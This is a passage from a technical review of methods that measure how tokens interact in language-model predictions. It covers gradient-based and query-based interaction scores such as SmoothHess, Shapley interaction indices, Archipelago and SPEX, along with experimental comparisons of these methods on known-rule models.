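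Their own method smooths the output of the whole network. It averages $F$ over random shifts $\delta$ around the input and takes the Hessian of that average. For shifts with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, a result known as Stein's lemma gives an estimate that needs only first derivatives:

$$H \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \delta_k\,\big[\nabla F(x + \delta_k)\big]^\top$$

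The entry for two inputs measures whether the slope for one tends to be higher when the random shift increases the other. Because the estimate may not be symmetric, Torop and colleagues average it with its transpose. On the toy function, SmoothHess stayed close to 2.5 except at the smallest amounts of smoothing.

SmoothHess describes a neighbourhood of the input. It uses no baseline, so its scores do not add up to the change in output from a baseline, and they do not measure the effect of removing a token. The scores also depend on the size of the neighbourhood, which $\sigma$ sets. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at (1, 1), SmoothHess gives a mixed derivative of about 0.21 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and practically zero when $\sigma$ is 0.1.

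Torop and colleagues used images and lung-function data, not text. The problem of zero second derivatives is also less severe for language models. Attention layers multiply and normalise activations, so a transformer's Hessian is generally not zero even if the model uses ReLU elsewhere. Many transformers also use smooth functions instead of ReLU.

### Integrated Directional Gradients

Pairs are too small a unit for many phrases. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021), in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, score groups of any size, which they take from a sentence's grammatical parse tree. For a group $S$, let $z_S$ be the displacement from the baseline for the features in the group and zero for all others. The group's score is the average slope in that direction along IG's path:

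$$\mathrm{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\cdot\frac{z_S}{\lVert z_S\rVert}\,d\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i\in S}\mathrm{IG}_i}{\lVert z_S\rVert}$$

The second equality, which follows from the definition of IG, shows that this score is the sum of the members' IG scores divided by the length of the displacement. Sikdar and colleagues present it as a measure of the interaction within the group, but it contains no second derivatives and cannot distinguish an interaction from a sum. For AND, OR and the half-sum, the scores are the same in all three cases: 0.71 for the pair and 0.5 for each token.

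The method then takes absolute values and divides each by their total over all groups. The resulting shares are called dividends, but they are not the Harsanyi dividends $J(S)$. In the half-sum, where the tokens do not interact, the pair has a dividend of 41 per cent. A phrase's final value is its own dividend plus those of all the smaller groups inside it.

Sikdar and colleagues require that these values are never negative, and that the value of two groups together is at least the sum of their separate values. This rules out redundancy by assumption. In their example sentence, "Frenetic but not really funny", the phrases add little to the scores of their words. "Frenetic" scores 0.269 and "but" scores 0.137, for a sum of 0.406, and the phrase "Frenetic but" scores 0.407. The score of "not really funny" is also within 0.001 of the sum of its words.

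The master's thesis *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients* (Ballestero Ribó, 2025) tested the method on a BERT model that detects hate speech. The method's word scores agreed best with the words people had marked, but they predicted the model's behaviour less well than IG or SHAP. Its phrase scores predicted behaviour well, which Ballestero Ribó takes as a sign that the method captures dependencies other methods overlook. But a phrase can matter to a prediction without its words interacting, so this result is not evidence that the method measures interactions.

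### Flat regions and Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) also use second derivatives in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, but to score single tokens. They argue that IG gives tokens too little credit when its path runs through a flat region. Their example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, with a baseline of (−1, −1) and an input of (0, 0). The output is zero along the whole path, so both IG scores are zero, even though increasing $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

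IG attributes the change in output between the baseline and the input. The output is the same at both, so zero is the correct result. The point (2.1, 0) lies outside the range between them, so IG does not measure what happens there. Second derivatives would not help either, because they are also zero at (0, 0).

The same is true of $\ln(1 + e^z)$, a smooth function that Pramanik and colleagues mention. At $z = -10$, its slope and second derivative are both close to zero, at about 0.000045.

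If the output changes substantially between the baseline and the input, then by completeness the IG scores cannot all be close to zero, provided the approximation uses enough steps. But IG can still give no credit to an individual token that the output depends on, as in the function $h$ from the previous section.

HETA combines three quantities into a score for each token:

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma K_i)$$

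$M_i$ is the token's share of the information that reaches the target position through the attention layers. $S_i$ measures the size of the second derivatives of the target's log-probability at the real input. Pramanik and colleagues estimate this size with random vectors. $K_i$ measures how much the distribution over possible next tokens changes when the analyst masks token $i$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

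HETA still gives one score per token, so it cannot show which tokens interact. Its formula for $S_i$ uses only second derivatives within a token's own embedding and leaves out the mixed derivatives between tokens, although an appendix defines $S_i$ to include them. $K_i$ is single-token ablation with a different measure of change. Like any ablation score, it includes interactions but combines them with the token's own effect.

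Pramanik and colleagues report large improvements from HETA on four language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In one test, they perturb the input according to the attribution scores and measure how far the output distribution shifts. On GPT-J, using texts with distracting sentences, HETA scored 10.3, compared with 1.87 for IG and 2.05 for the best alternative.

Several of the numbers reported for HETA are hard to accept. One test subtracts the share of credit on an irrelevant passage from the share on the relevant evidence. The shares add up to 1, so the difference cannot exceed 1, but HETA's results range from 4.25 to 5.10. The running times for GPT-J are also identical for inputs of 512 and 1,024 tokens in three versions of the method.

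A more conventional test, which deletes tokens in order of their scores, shows a much smaller advantage for HETA. It scored 0.60, compared with 0.59 for GiLOT (a method based on optimal transport) and 0.52 for IG. The second derivatives appear to contribute least of HETA's three quantities. The full method ranked at least one token from the evidence among its top five in 86 per cent of cases. This fell to 77 per cent without the second derivatives, 73 per cent without masking and 70 per cent without the attention term.

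## Measuring interactions by removing several tokens at once

Black-box methods can measure interactions as well as separate effects, contrary to the last step of the common view. The formula for $J(S)$ uses only ordinary outputs, so an analyst who runs the model on all $2^n$ combinations of kept and removed tokens can calculate every interaction. The limit is the number of runs, or queries, and most of the methods below aim to reduce it.

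### The number of queries

| Tokens | Pairs | Triples | Queries for all pairs | Queries for all pairs and triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 211 | 1,351 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | 5,051 | 166,751 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | 500,501 | 166,667,501 |

At ten queries a second, measuring every pair of tokens in a 1,000-token text takes about 14 hours, and measuring every pair and triple takes about 193 days. Testing every possible combination of tokens takes about a million queries for a 20-token text and more than $10^{30}$ for a 100-token text.

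Measuring interactions between larger units, such as sentences, takes fewer queries. If the 1,000 tokens form 40 sentences, there are only 780 pairs of sentences, and measuring them all takes 821 queries. The interaction between two sentences is the sum of all token interactions that involve both sentences and no others. An analyst can split the sentences that interact into words and measure again, but this can miss pairs of sentences whose positive and negative token interactions cancel.

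### A screen with 2n + 2 queries

A much cheaper test shows which tokens take part in interactions, without showing which tokens they interact with. It uses the subtraction mentioned earlier, a token's ablation score minus its main effect, which leaves the net sum of its interactions:

$$R_i = A_i - \big[F(x_{\{i\}}) - F(x')\big] = \sum_{S \ni i,\; |S| \ge 2} J(S)$$

This takes one query for the full text, one for the baseline, $n$ with one token removed, and $n$ with only one token kept. For 1,000 tokens, that is 2,002 queries, about twice as many as ablation alone.

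In OR, each token has an ablation score of 0 and a main effect of 1, so its net interaction is 0 − 1 = −1. The table gives the values for the other test functions, including the two three-token functions $f$ and $g$ that neither ablation nor IG could distinguish.

| Function | Ablation score | Effect alone | Net interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | −1 | 1 | −2 |
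| Half-sum | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| $f$ | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| $g$ | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The screen works equally well for longer lists of redundant tokens. If any one of ten French words is enough for a classifier, each word has an ablation score of 0, an effect of 1 on its own, and a net interaction of −1.

The screen measures $R_i$, the ordinary four-run interaction between token $i$ and the rest of the text, treated as one large token. A nonzero $R_i$ proves that token $i$ interacts with something in the rest of the text, but the token may still interact when $R_i$ is zero, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

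Interactions cancel in a common case, the earlier example of a question $q$ and two passages that both contain the answer, where the output was $q(c_1 + c_2 - c_1c_2)$. Each passage has an interaction of 1 with the question and a three-way interaction of −1 with the question and the other passage, so its net interaction is zero. Keeping the question in every run turns the function into an OR of the two passages, so each passage then has a net interaction of −1.

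There is no obvious adjustment of this kind for $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 - x_4)$. All ten outputs in its screen are zero, but keeping only tokens 1 and 2 gives an output of 1.

### Group ablation

Group ablation removes a set of tokens $G$ together. By the same subtraction that gave the ablation theorem, its score is

$$A_G = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus G}) = \sum_{S \cap G \neq \emptyset} J(S)$$

The score for removing the tokens in $G$ together includes their main effects, their interactions with each other and their interactions with the rest of the text. A high score therefore does not mean that the tokens interact. For example, removing both tokens gives a score of 1 for AND, OR and the half-sum, even though the tokens do not interact in the half-sum.

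To isolate the interaction, the analyst has to compare the group's score with the separate ablation scores:

$$A_1 + A_2 - A_{\{1,2\}} = \sum_{S \supseteq \{1,2\}} J(S)$$

This gives 2 − 1 = 1 for AND, 0 − 1 = −1 for OR and 1 − 1 = 0 for the half-sum. It measures how the two tokens interact when all other tokens are present, whereas $J(\{1,2\})$ measures their interaction when all others are absent. If a model needs all three words of "kicked the bucket", the interaction between "kicked" and "bucket" is 1 by the first measure and 0 by the second.

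Group ablation is most useful when the analyst already suspects that a particular group of tokens interacts. In the legal prompt that names the defendant three times, replacing all three mentions in one extra query shows whether the name affects the advice.

### Interaction indices

The four-run difference for a pair can be calculated with any set $T$ of other tokens in place:

$$\Delta_{ij}(T) = F(x_{T \cup \{i,j\}}) - F(x_{T \cup \{i\}}) - F(x_{T \cup \{j\}}) + F(x_T)$$

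When $T$ is empty, this is $J(\{i,j\})$. When $T$ is the rest of the text, it is the comparison from group ablation. Several indices from game theory combine the values for these two choices of $T$ with the values for all the choices in between.

The Shapley interaction index averages $\Delta_{ij}(T)$ over contexts, choosing first the size of $T$ at random and then its members. For a set $S$ of any size, this is equivalent to

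$$I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{J(T)}{|T| - |S| + 1}$$

For a single token, the formula gives the Shapley value. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) points out that the single-token scores already add up to the total change in output, so the scores for pairs and larger sets are additional to that total. The index therefore does not divide the change among tokens and interactions.

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) defines an index that does. The analyst chooses a maximum order $k$. Each set smaller than $k$ receives exactly $J(S)$, and each set of size $k$ receives its own interaction plus an equal share of every larger interaction that contains it:

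$$I(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{J(T)}{\binom{|T|}{k}} \qquad \text{for } |S| = k$$

Tsai and colleagues object that this rule puts too much weight on the largest sets it reports. Their own index, Faith-Shap, treats the problem as one of prediction. It assigns a score $E_S$ to every set of up to $\ell$ tokens, so that adding the scores of all the sets within $T$ predicts the output for $T$ as closely as possible:

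$$\min_E \sum_{T} w(T)\Big[F(x_T) - \sum_{S \subseteq T,\; |S| \le \ell} E_S\Big]^2$$

The weights $w(T)$ are those that produce the Shapley value when $\ell = 1$, and the prediction must be exact for the baseline and the full text. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only best-fit index that keeps the standard properties of the Shapley value, including completeness.

The table shows the scores each method assigns for the three-word idiom $x_1x_2x_3$ when it is limited to single tokens and pairs. The last row repeats the Integrated Hessians scores from the previous section for comparison.

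| Method | Each token | Each pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Shapley–Taylor, $k = 2$ | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, $\ell = 2$ | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 |

Faith-Shap gives each word a negative score, although no word has any effect alone. These scores make sense only as parts of a prediction, which is −⅙ for one word, ⅙ for two words and 1 for the whole idiom. The true outputs are 0, 0 and 1. The Shapley–Taylor scores are exact for one word but predict ⅓ for two. Faith-Shap is therefore better for predicting the effect of other removals, and Shapley–Taylor is better for getting correct main effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly say that whether the emphasis on the largest sets is an advantage depends on the goal. If the maximum order equals the number of tokens, the two indices agree, and both give $J(S)$ for every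 set.

None of this reduces the computation by much. These indices score every set of up to $k$ tokens, so for an input of $n$ tokens the number of scores grows as $n^k$.

### Archipelago

The method in *How does this interaction affect me?*, called Archipelago, separates finding interactions from scoring them. To find pairs, it calculates the four-run difference in only two contexts, the full text and the baseline, and averages the squares:

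$$\omega_{ij} = \tfrac12\Big[\Delta_{ij}(N \setminus \{i,j\})^2 + \Delta_{ij}(\emptyset)^2\Big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all tokens. Squaring prevents the effects measured in the two contexts from cancelling, but it discards their sign. Archipelago then merges overlapping pairs, so if tokens 1 and 2 interact and tokens 2 and 3 interact, all three form one group. For $n$ tokens, the search takes $n^2 + n + 2$ queries, or about a million for 1,000 tokens.

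A group's score is the change it produces when the analyst keeps it and sets everything else to the baseline:

$$\phi(G) = F(x_G) - F(x') = \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq G} J(S)$$

Like group ablation, this score mixes main effects with interactions. The Archipelago paper defends this choice with the example of two negative adjectives, "bad" and "awful". They interact positively, like the redundant adjectives described earlier, but most readers would expect an explanation to mark the pair as negative, and $\phi$ does. It measures how the words affect the output together, and the search has already established that they interact.

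The search relies on the assumption that no interaction of more than three tokens depends on a mixture of present and absent tokens. The paper argues that blanks are meaningless, so they should not combine with real words in special ways. Redundancy can break this assumption. Suppose a model reports a death if the text contains "kicked the bucket" or "died", and the text contains both. "Kicked" and "bucket" interact only when "the" is present and "died" is absent. In the full text "died" is present, and at the baseline "the" is absent, so both differences are zero and the search misses the pair. It does find that each word of the idiom interacts with "died", and merging puts all four words in one group. The group is correct, but it doesn't show that three of the words form an idiom and the fourth can replace it.

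### How SPEX finds interactions

Testing every pair of tokens is wasteful if only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that assumes only a few do. It removes many tokens at once in carefully chosen patterns, then infers which small set of interactions could have produced the outputs.

SPEX describes the model with a Fourier transform, which writes the output for any set $T$ of kept inputs as

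$$F(x_T) = \sum_{S} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, c_S$$

Each set $S$ has one coefficient $c_S$. It counts with a plus sign if $T$ contains an even number of the members of $S$, and with a minus sign if the number is odd. The coefficients contain the same information as the interactions, and the conversion is

$$J(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{R \supseteq S} c_R$$

For AND, all four coefficients have magnitude ¼. For XOR, only the coefficients for the empty set (½) and the pair (−½) are nonzero.

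SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that these belong to small sets. It then proceeds as follows:

1. **Random masks.** Each input receives a random string of eight bits. SPEX then goes through all 256 possible eight-bit strings and creates one mask for each. A mask keeps an input if the two strings share an odd number of 1s.
2. **Bins.** A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 numbers. Each number is the sum of the coefficients of many sets, but if few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one large coefficient.
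3. **Flips.** To find out which set a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the 256 masks with a fixed selection of inputs flipped from kept to removed or the reverse. This changes the coefficient's sign if the selection contains an odd number of the set's members. For "never" and "fails", flipping "never" alone reverses the sign, while flipping both words leaves it unchanged.
4. **Decoding.** The selections come from a BCH code, a type of code that corrects transmission errors in digital communication. The pattern of sign changes identifies the set even if other coefficients have corrupted some of the signs. In the basic version of the decoder, the set's size and the number of wrong signs may add up to at most five.
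5. **Subtraction.** SPEX runs the procedure with three independent assignments of bits. Once it has identified a coefficient, it subtracts it from the matching bins in all three. This may leave a single large coefficient in a bin that previously contained two, so SPEX decodes again until it finds nothing new.

The result is a short list of coefficients that predicts the output for any mask. An analyst can compute $J(S)$, Shapley values or any of the indices above from these coefficients without running the model again.

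For about 1,000 inputs, SPEX's standard setting uses 55 selections plus the unflipped masks, for a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries. This is less than a tenth of the number needed to measure all pairs directly, and SPEX can also find larger sets. It doesn't save queries when there are few inputs. For 14 inputs, SPEX uses 21,504 queries, while running every combination takes 16,384.

### Results for SPEX

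Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three datasets:

- **Sentiment:** 160 film reviews, with words as inputs and DistilBERT as the model.
- **HotpotQA:** 100 questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as inputs and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters.
- **DROP:** 100 questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic on a paragraph, with words as inputs and the same Llama model.

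They then drew 10,000 new random masks for each example and measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output. They scored this faithfulness with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for an explanation that does no better than always predicting the average. In the table, the single-input column gives the better score of LIME and the Banzhaf value, which both give each input its own weight. The last column gives the best score among the indices that score pairs or larger sets, where at least one of them could be run.

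| Dataset and inputs | SPEX | Single-input scores | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |

Kang and colleagues summarise the improvement over single-input scores as about 20 per cent. With more than 63 inputs, the gain in $R^2$ ranges from 0.04 to 0.24, depending on the dataset and the number of inputs. They also say that SPEX can handle about 1,000 inputs, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. This somewhat overstates the difference, because in their own tests an index limited to pairs ran on up to 63 inputs and did about as well as SPEX. The main advance is beyond 63 inputs, where none of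 the competing interaction indices could run.

Another test removed the inputs that each method ranked as most influential from the full text. On long inputs, SPEX's removals changed the output more than those of any single-input method. This is useful evidence because it concerns edits to the original text.

Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to GPT-4o mini, a closed OpenAI model. They used an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model had to say whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" was true or false, and it wrongly answered "false" 92.1 per cent of the time. Kang and colleagues scored each masked prompt by the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false".

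Single-word Shapley values showed that both occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative interaction among four words: both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original trolley problem, which these words bring to mind. They did not test this explanation, for example by replacing the trolley with another vehicle. Still, the result shows that black-box methods can estimate interactions as well as separate effects, since SPEX found this one without access to the model's gradients.

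### ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of queries take a lot of compute for a large model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce the number by assuming that interactions are hierarchical as well as sparse. Hierarchical means that if a set has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets usually do too. They checked this on 20 examples from sentiment analysis and image captioning by taking the sets with the largest coefficients and removing one member at a time. On average, more than 80 per cent of the resulting subsets were also among the sets with the largest coefficients.

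ProxySPEX replaces the coded masks with random ones and fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. The method then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients, without querying the language model again, and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to predict the outputs as accurately as the full set.

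Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX matches the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the queries, or about 2,000 for 100 inputs, compared with about 20,000 for SPEX. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for a larger image-and-text model, because fitting the trees also takes time. With about 5,300 queries for 100 inputs, ProxySPEX identified more influential inputs than a linear model on all four datasets, while SPEX did so only on the film reviews.

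Decision trees find hierarchical interactions easily because they split on one input at a time. In AND, the average output over random masks is 0 when the first token is absent and ½ when it is present, so a tree can split on that token and then on the second. In XOR, the average is ½ whether the first token is present or absent, so splitting on it first does not improve the fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees perform poorly when large sets of inputs matter but their subsets do not.

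The hierarchy can appear even when there are no smaller interactions in the sense of $J(S)$. The idiom $x_1x_2x_3$ has no main effects and no pairwise interactions, yet all eight of its Fourier coefficients have a size of ⅛, so it is perfectly hierarchical by ProxySPEX's measure. Part of the observed hierarchy may therefore come from the Fourier description, which represents every AND with equal-sized coefficients on all subsets of its tokens.

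### What random masks miss

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the interactions are not sparse. Redundancy is again a likely cause. If any one of ten mentions of a fact is enough for the answer, a random mask affects the answer only when it removes all ten, which happens once in 1,024 times. Every non-empty set of mentions therefore has a coefficient of only 1/1,024. SPEX would probably treat such small coefficients as noise and report that the fact has no effect. The faithfulness score would hardly fall, because the test masks almost never remove all ten mentions either. Group ablation would reveal the dependence with one more query, if the analyst thought to look for repeated mentions.

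The same calculation applies to an AND of ten tokens, but random masks that keep each token with probability 1/2 keep all ten only once in 1,024 times on average. Random masks work well for interactions among a few tokens, where every combination of present and absent tokens occurs often.

The masked texts are also very unnatural. Kang and colleagues replace each removed word with an unknown-word token, and a random mask removes half of the words on average. For a 1,000-word review, nearly all random masks remove between 450 and 550 words. A high $R^2$ therefore shows that SPEX predicts the model's response to texts with about half their words missing. The model may combine words differently in the intact review. Kang and colleagues did not compare other replacements, so it is unclear how much the interactions depend on using the unknown-word token.

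Human annotations provide only a weak check. HotpotQA marks the sentences that a person needs to answer each question, and SPEX recovered more of them than the interaction indices did. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. But Sanchez and Yu (2026) object in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* that the annotations only list sentences, while SPEX reports combinations of them. The list cannot confirm that the model needed the sentences together. The recovery score has the same weakness, since it gives a single marked sentence as much credit as a set of three.

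Sanchez and Yu propose five tiers of evidence for judging explanation methods and find that SPEX partly meets three. It does not address the other two, which require that different users understand the results in the same way and that new experiments confirm what the explanations predict. The criticism has some credibility because Yu is also a co-author of SPEX.

### Noise in sampled answers

With text-only access, an interaction of order $k$ combines $2^k$ estimates, each with its own sampling error. Suppose the output is the probability that the model answers "yes", estimated from 100 sampled answers per input. The standard error is at most 0.05 for a single estimate, 0.10 for a pairwise interaction, 0.14 for a three-way interaction and 0.28 for a five-way one.

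Reducing the error takes many more answers, because there are more outputs to estimate and each needs greater precision. In the worst case, a standard error of 0.02 requires the following numbers:

| Order of the interaction | Outputs to estimate | Answers for each output | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 20,000 | 640,000 |

The total quadruples with each additional token, and it covers only one interaction.

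Random masks use the answers more efficiently, because every answer helps to estimate every Fourier coefficient. With one answer for each of 40,000 random masks, sampling noise adds an error of at most 0.0025 to a coefficient. Converting a three-way coefficient into an interaction multiplies this error by eight, to 0.02. Random masks give this precision for all triples at once, using as many answers as the direct method needs for a single triple. The calculation assumes that no larger set containing the triple has a sizeable coefficient, and that the analyst has separated the coefficients from one another, as the decoding in SPEX is meant to do. Kang and colleagues used logits or log-probabilities in all their tests on text, so they did not examine how well SPEX works with sampled answers.

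Searching many sets of tokens also produces false alarms. If none of the 499,500 pairs in a 1,000-token text interacted, a test at the 5 per cent level would flag about 25,000 of them. An analyst can use one batch of answers to select the strongest candidates and a new batch to test them. Retesting 20 pairs with a standard error of 0.05 for each takes at most 32,000 answers.

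## Experimental comparisons of the methods

To test whether a method finds interactions, researchers need a model whose interactions they know in advance. Only two studies in this section come close to having one. In one, small networks learned artificial languages with simple rules, and in the other, a larger model learned rules about invented words. The remaining studies compare how methods rank tokens, pairs or spans. These comparisons can show which method's scores best predict the effect of an edit, but not whether a method has found a joint effect.

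### Small networks that learned known rules

In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small recurrent networks to tell well-formed strings from strings with one error. The networks reached 100 per cent accuracy on training and test data, so Jumelet and Zuidema assume that the networks had learned the grammar and not a shortcut. If so, a good interaction method should give its highest scores to symbols that the grammar links.

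The main test used strings of up to 20 symbols made of two types of nested brackets, such as "([])", in which every bracket has exactly one partner. For each bracket, the test ranked its interactions with all the others and recorded the true partner's position from 0 (last) to 1 (first). Random interaction scores would put the partner at about 0.5 on average.

They repeated the test with several baselines. The table shows three of them: all-zero embeddings, a swap of round brackets for square ones and vice versa, and replacements sampled from well-formed strings that share the remaining brackets.

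| Method | Zeros | Swapped type | Sampled to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | – |

The baseline mattered more than the choice between most of these methods. Changing the baseline raised the Shapley interaction index from little better than chance to a perfect score on the same network and strings.

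The swap works well because changing the type of one bracket in a pair makes the string invalid, while changing both keeps it valid. Suppose the network outputs 1 for valid strings and 0 for invalid ones. With all other brackets unchanged, the four-run difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for two partners and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for two brackets from different pairs. All brackets therefore interact, since one error anywhere makes the string invalid, but partners interact twice as strongly.

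The same calculation suggests why Archipelago did so badly. It merges overlapping pairs that interact, and here every pair interacts, so the whole string can end up as one group. Partners are easier to identify with the Shapley interaction index because it averages over contexts. The difference is never negative for two partners, but for brackets from different pairs its sign depends on whether their own partners are still in place, so those values partly cancel.

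Group ablation's perfect score is harder to interpret. Jumelet and Zuidema define group ablation as the output for the full string minus the output with both symbols replaced. Replacing two partners leaves the string valid, so the pair scores 1 − 1 = 0, while any other pair scores 1 − 0 = 1. The true partner therefore comes last unless the ranking treats the smallest change as the strongest interaction. An analyst who did not already know the grammar would have no reason to rank the pairs that way.

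In a simpler language, the first two symbols must be identical and the rest are random. Integrated Hessians scored 0.81 with a baseline of zeros, 1.00 with baselines sampled from well-formed strings, and 0.31 with baselines sampled from corrupted ones. The gap between the last two scores may be partly due to the size of the interaction itself. The language has three symbols, so if they are equally common, a randomly replaced symbol still matches its neighbour a third of the time. The interaction is then 1 − ⅓ − ⅓ + 1 = 4/3 with a well-formed baseline but only 1 − ⅓ − ⅓ + 0 = ⅓ with a corrupted one. Both Shapley indices ranked the pair first with either baseline, so the smaller interaction was still detectable.

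Jumelet and Zuidema conclude that Archipelago and Integrated Hessians "consistently fail" to retrieve the correct interactions, but in their own results for this language, each method reached 1.00 with one of the baselines. The conclusion is fair for the brackets and for palindromes, a third language in which each symbol in the first half has a counterpart in the second. With the best baseline for each method, group ablation and the Shapley interaction index scored 1.000 on palindromes, and Integrated Hessians scored 0.693.

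These results suggest that finding interactions does not require gradients. Every method that scored close to 1 on the brackets used only ordinary outputs, while the gradient method did worse with the same baselines. But the networks had only a single layer and 20 hidden units, and the evaluation covered only pairwise interactions.

### Grammatical links in English sentences

The second part of the same study used RoBERTa, a 2019 transformer related to BERT, which Jumelet and Zuidema had trained further to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. Nobody knows which interactions this model uses, so they used each sentence's dependency tree as a substitute. The tree links every word to the word it depends on (its parent), such as an article to its noun. They checked how highly each word's interaction with its parent ranked. They limited sentences to 14 tokens to keep the exact Shapley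 calculations feasible.

| Method | Zeros | Padding | Sampled word by word | Sampled jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group ablation | 0.702 | 0.757 | 0.518 | 0.491 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.746 | 0.668 | 0.714 | 0.696 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.741 | 0.708 | 0.704 | 0.658 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.577 | 0.516 | – | – |

Group ablation scored highest, at 0.757, but its score fell to chance when sampled words replaced padding. Integrated Hessians scored at most 0.577. The ranking of the baselines also changed, with zeros among the worst choices for the brackets and among the best for RoBERTa. A baseline that works for one model may therefore not work for another, even with the same attribution method.

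The group-ablation score is weak evidence of interactions because group ablation also counts each word's separate effect. For example, if verbs have unusually large effects and many words depend on a verb, a word's parent could rank well above chance without any interaction. The two Shapley indices avoid this problem because they assign zero interaction to every pair in an additive model. Their scores of up to 0.746 are better evidence that RoBERTa's interactions follow the dependency tree to some extent.

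A lower score does not necessarily mean that a method failed, because the model may combine words in ways the tree does not describe. Jumelet and Zuidema also found only a weak correlation (0.14) between how well the group-ablation scores matched the tree and the model's judgement of the sentence. They use the term "attribution generalisation problem" for the wider difficulty that a method's success on a small model with known rules does not guarantee its success on a large model whose rules are unknown.

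### Unique, redundant and joint evidence

In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) introduced a known rule into a larger model. The study concerns typed decision models, which take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. One, Laya, has open weights. Another, Jev, is available only through an API that rounds probabilities to two decimals.

Brom inserted five invented tokens into Laya's Portuguese training data and set the correct answers to follow three rules:

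- **Unique:** one token decides the answer alone.
- **Redundant:** either of two interchangeable tokens decides the answer.
- **Synergic:** two tokens decide the answer only when both are present.

The model learned all three rules in each of three training runs. Brom then ran the model on every combination of kept and deleted words, dividing longer texts into eight spans so that no text needed more than 256 runs. Brom calculated all the interaction effects $J(S)$ from the log-odds of the chosen option and checked whether they had the expected pattern.

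The pattern appeared in every test text for the redundant tokens, in 35 to 38 per cent of texts for the unique token, and in 3 to 6 per cent for the synergic tokens. The model had learned to answer correctly, but its outputs did not divide into main effects and interactions as the rules would suggest.

The two failures have different causes. The unique token alone pushed the probability so close to 1 that the computer's number format could not represent the difference, so the token's main effect could not be distinguished from its interactions. In the synergic case, each token alone moved the log-odds by a median of 2.4. A rise of that size would take an option from a probability of 0.20 to 0.73. The joint effect was about 17, roughly seven times as large, so the tokens interacted strongly, but in a pure AND neither token would have an effect alone.

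The result is also relevant to Jumelet and Zuidema's assumption that a perfectly trained network contains the interactions in its grammar. $J(S)$ depends on what the network outputs when words are missing, and perfect answers on complete texts do not determine those outputs.

Because of these failures, Brom compared detection methods only on the redundant tokens. Brom gave most methods probabilities rounded to two decimals to imitate a closed API. The F1 score combines the share of a method's labels that were correct with the share of all correct labels that it found. A perfect score is 1.

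| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index for pairs | 0.901 |
| HEDGE, a hierarchical method | 0.889 |
| Sign of the ablation score minus the effect alone | 0.773 |
| Exact interactions $J(S)$, without rounding | 0.632 |
| Brom's Bayesian model | 0.300 |

The third row is the net interaction $R_i$ from the screen, which takes $2n+2$ queries. For eight words, that is 18 queries instead of 256, and the screen still did better than the exact interactions. In this test, the Shapley index's averaging over contexts helped more than exact probabilities did.

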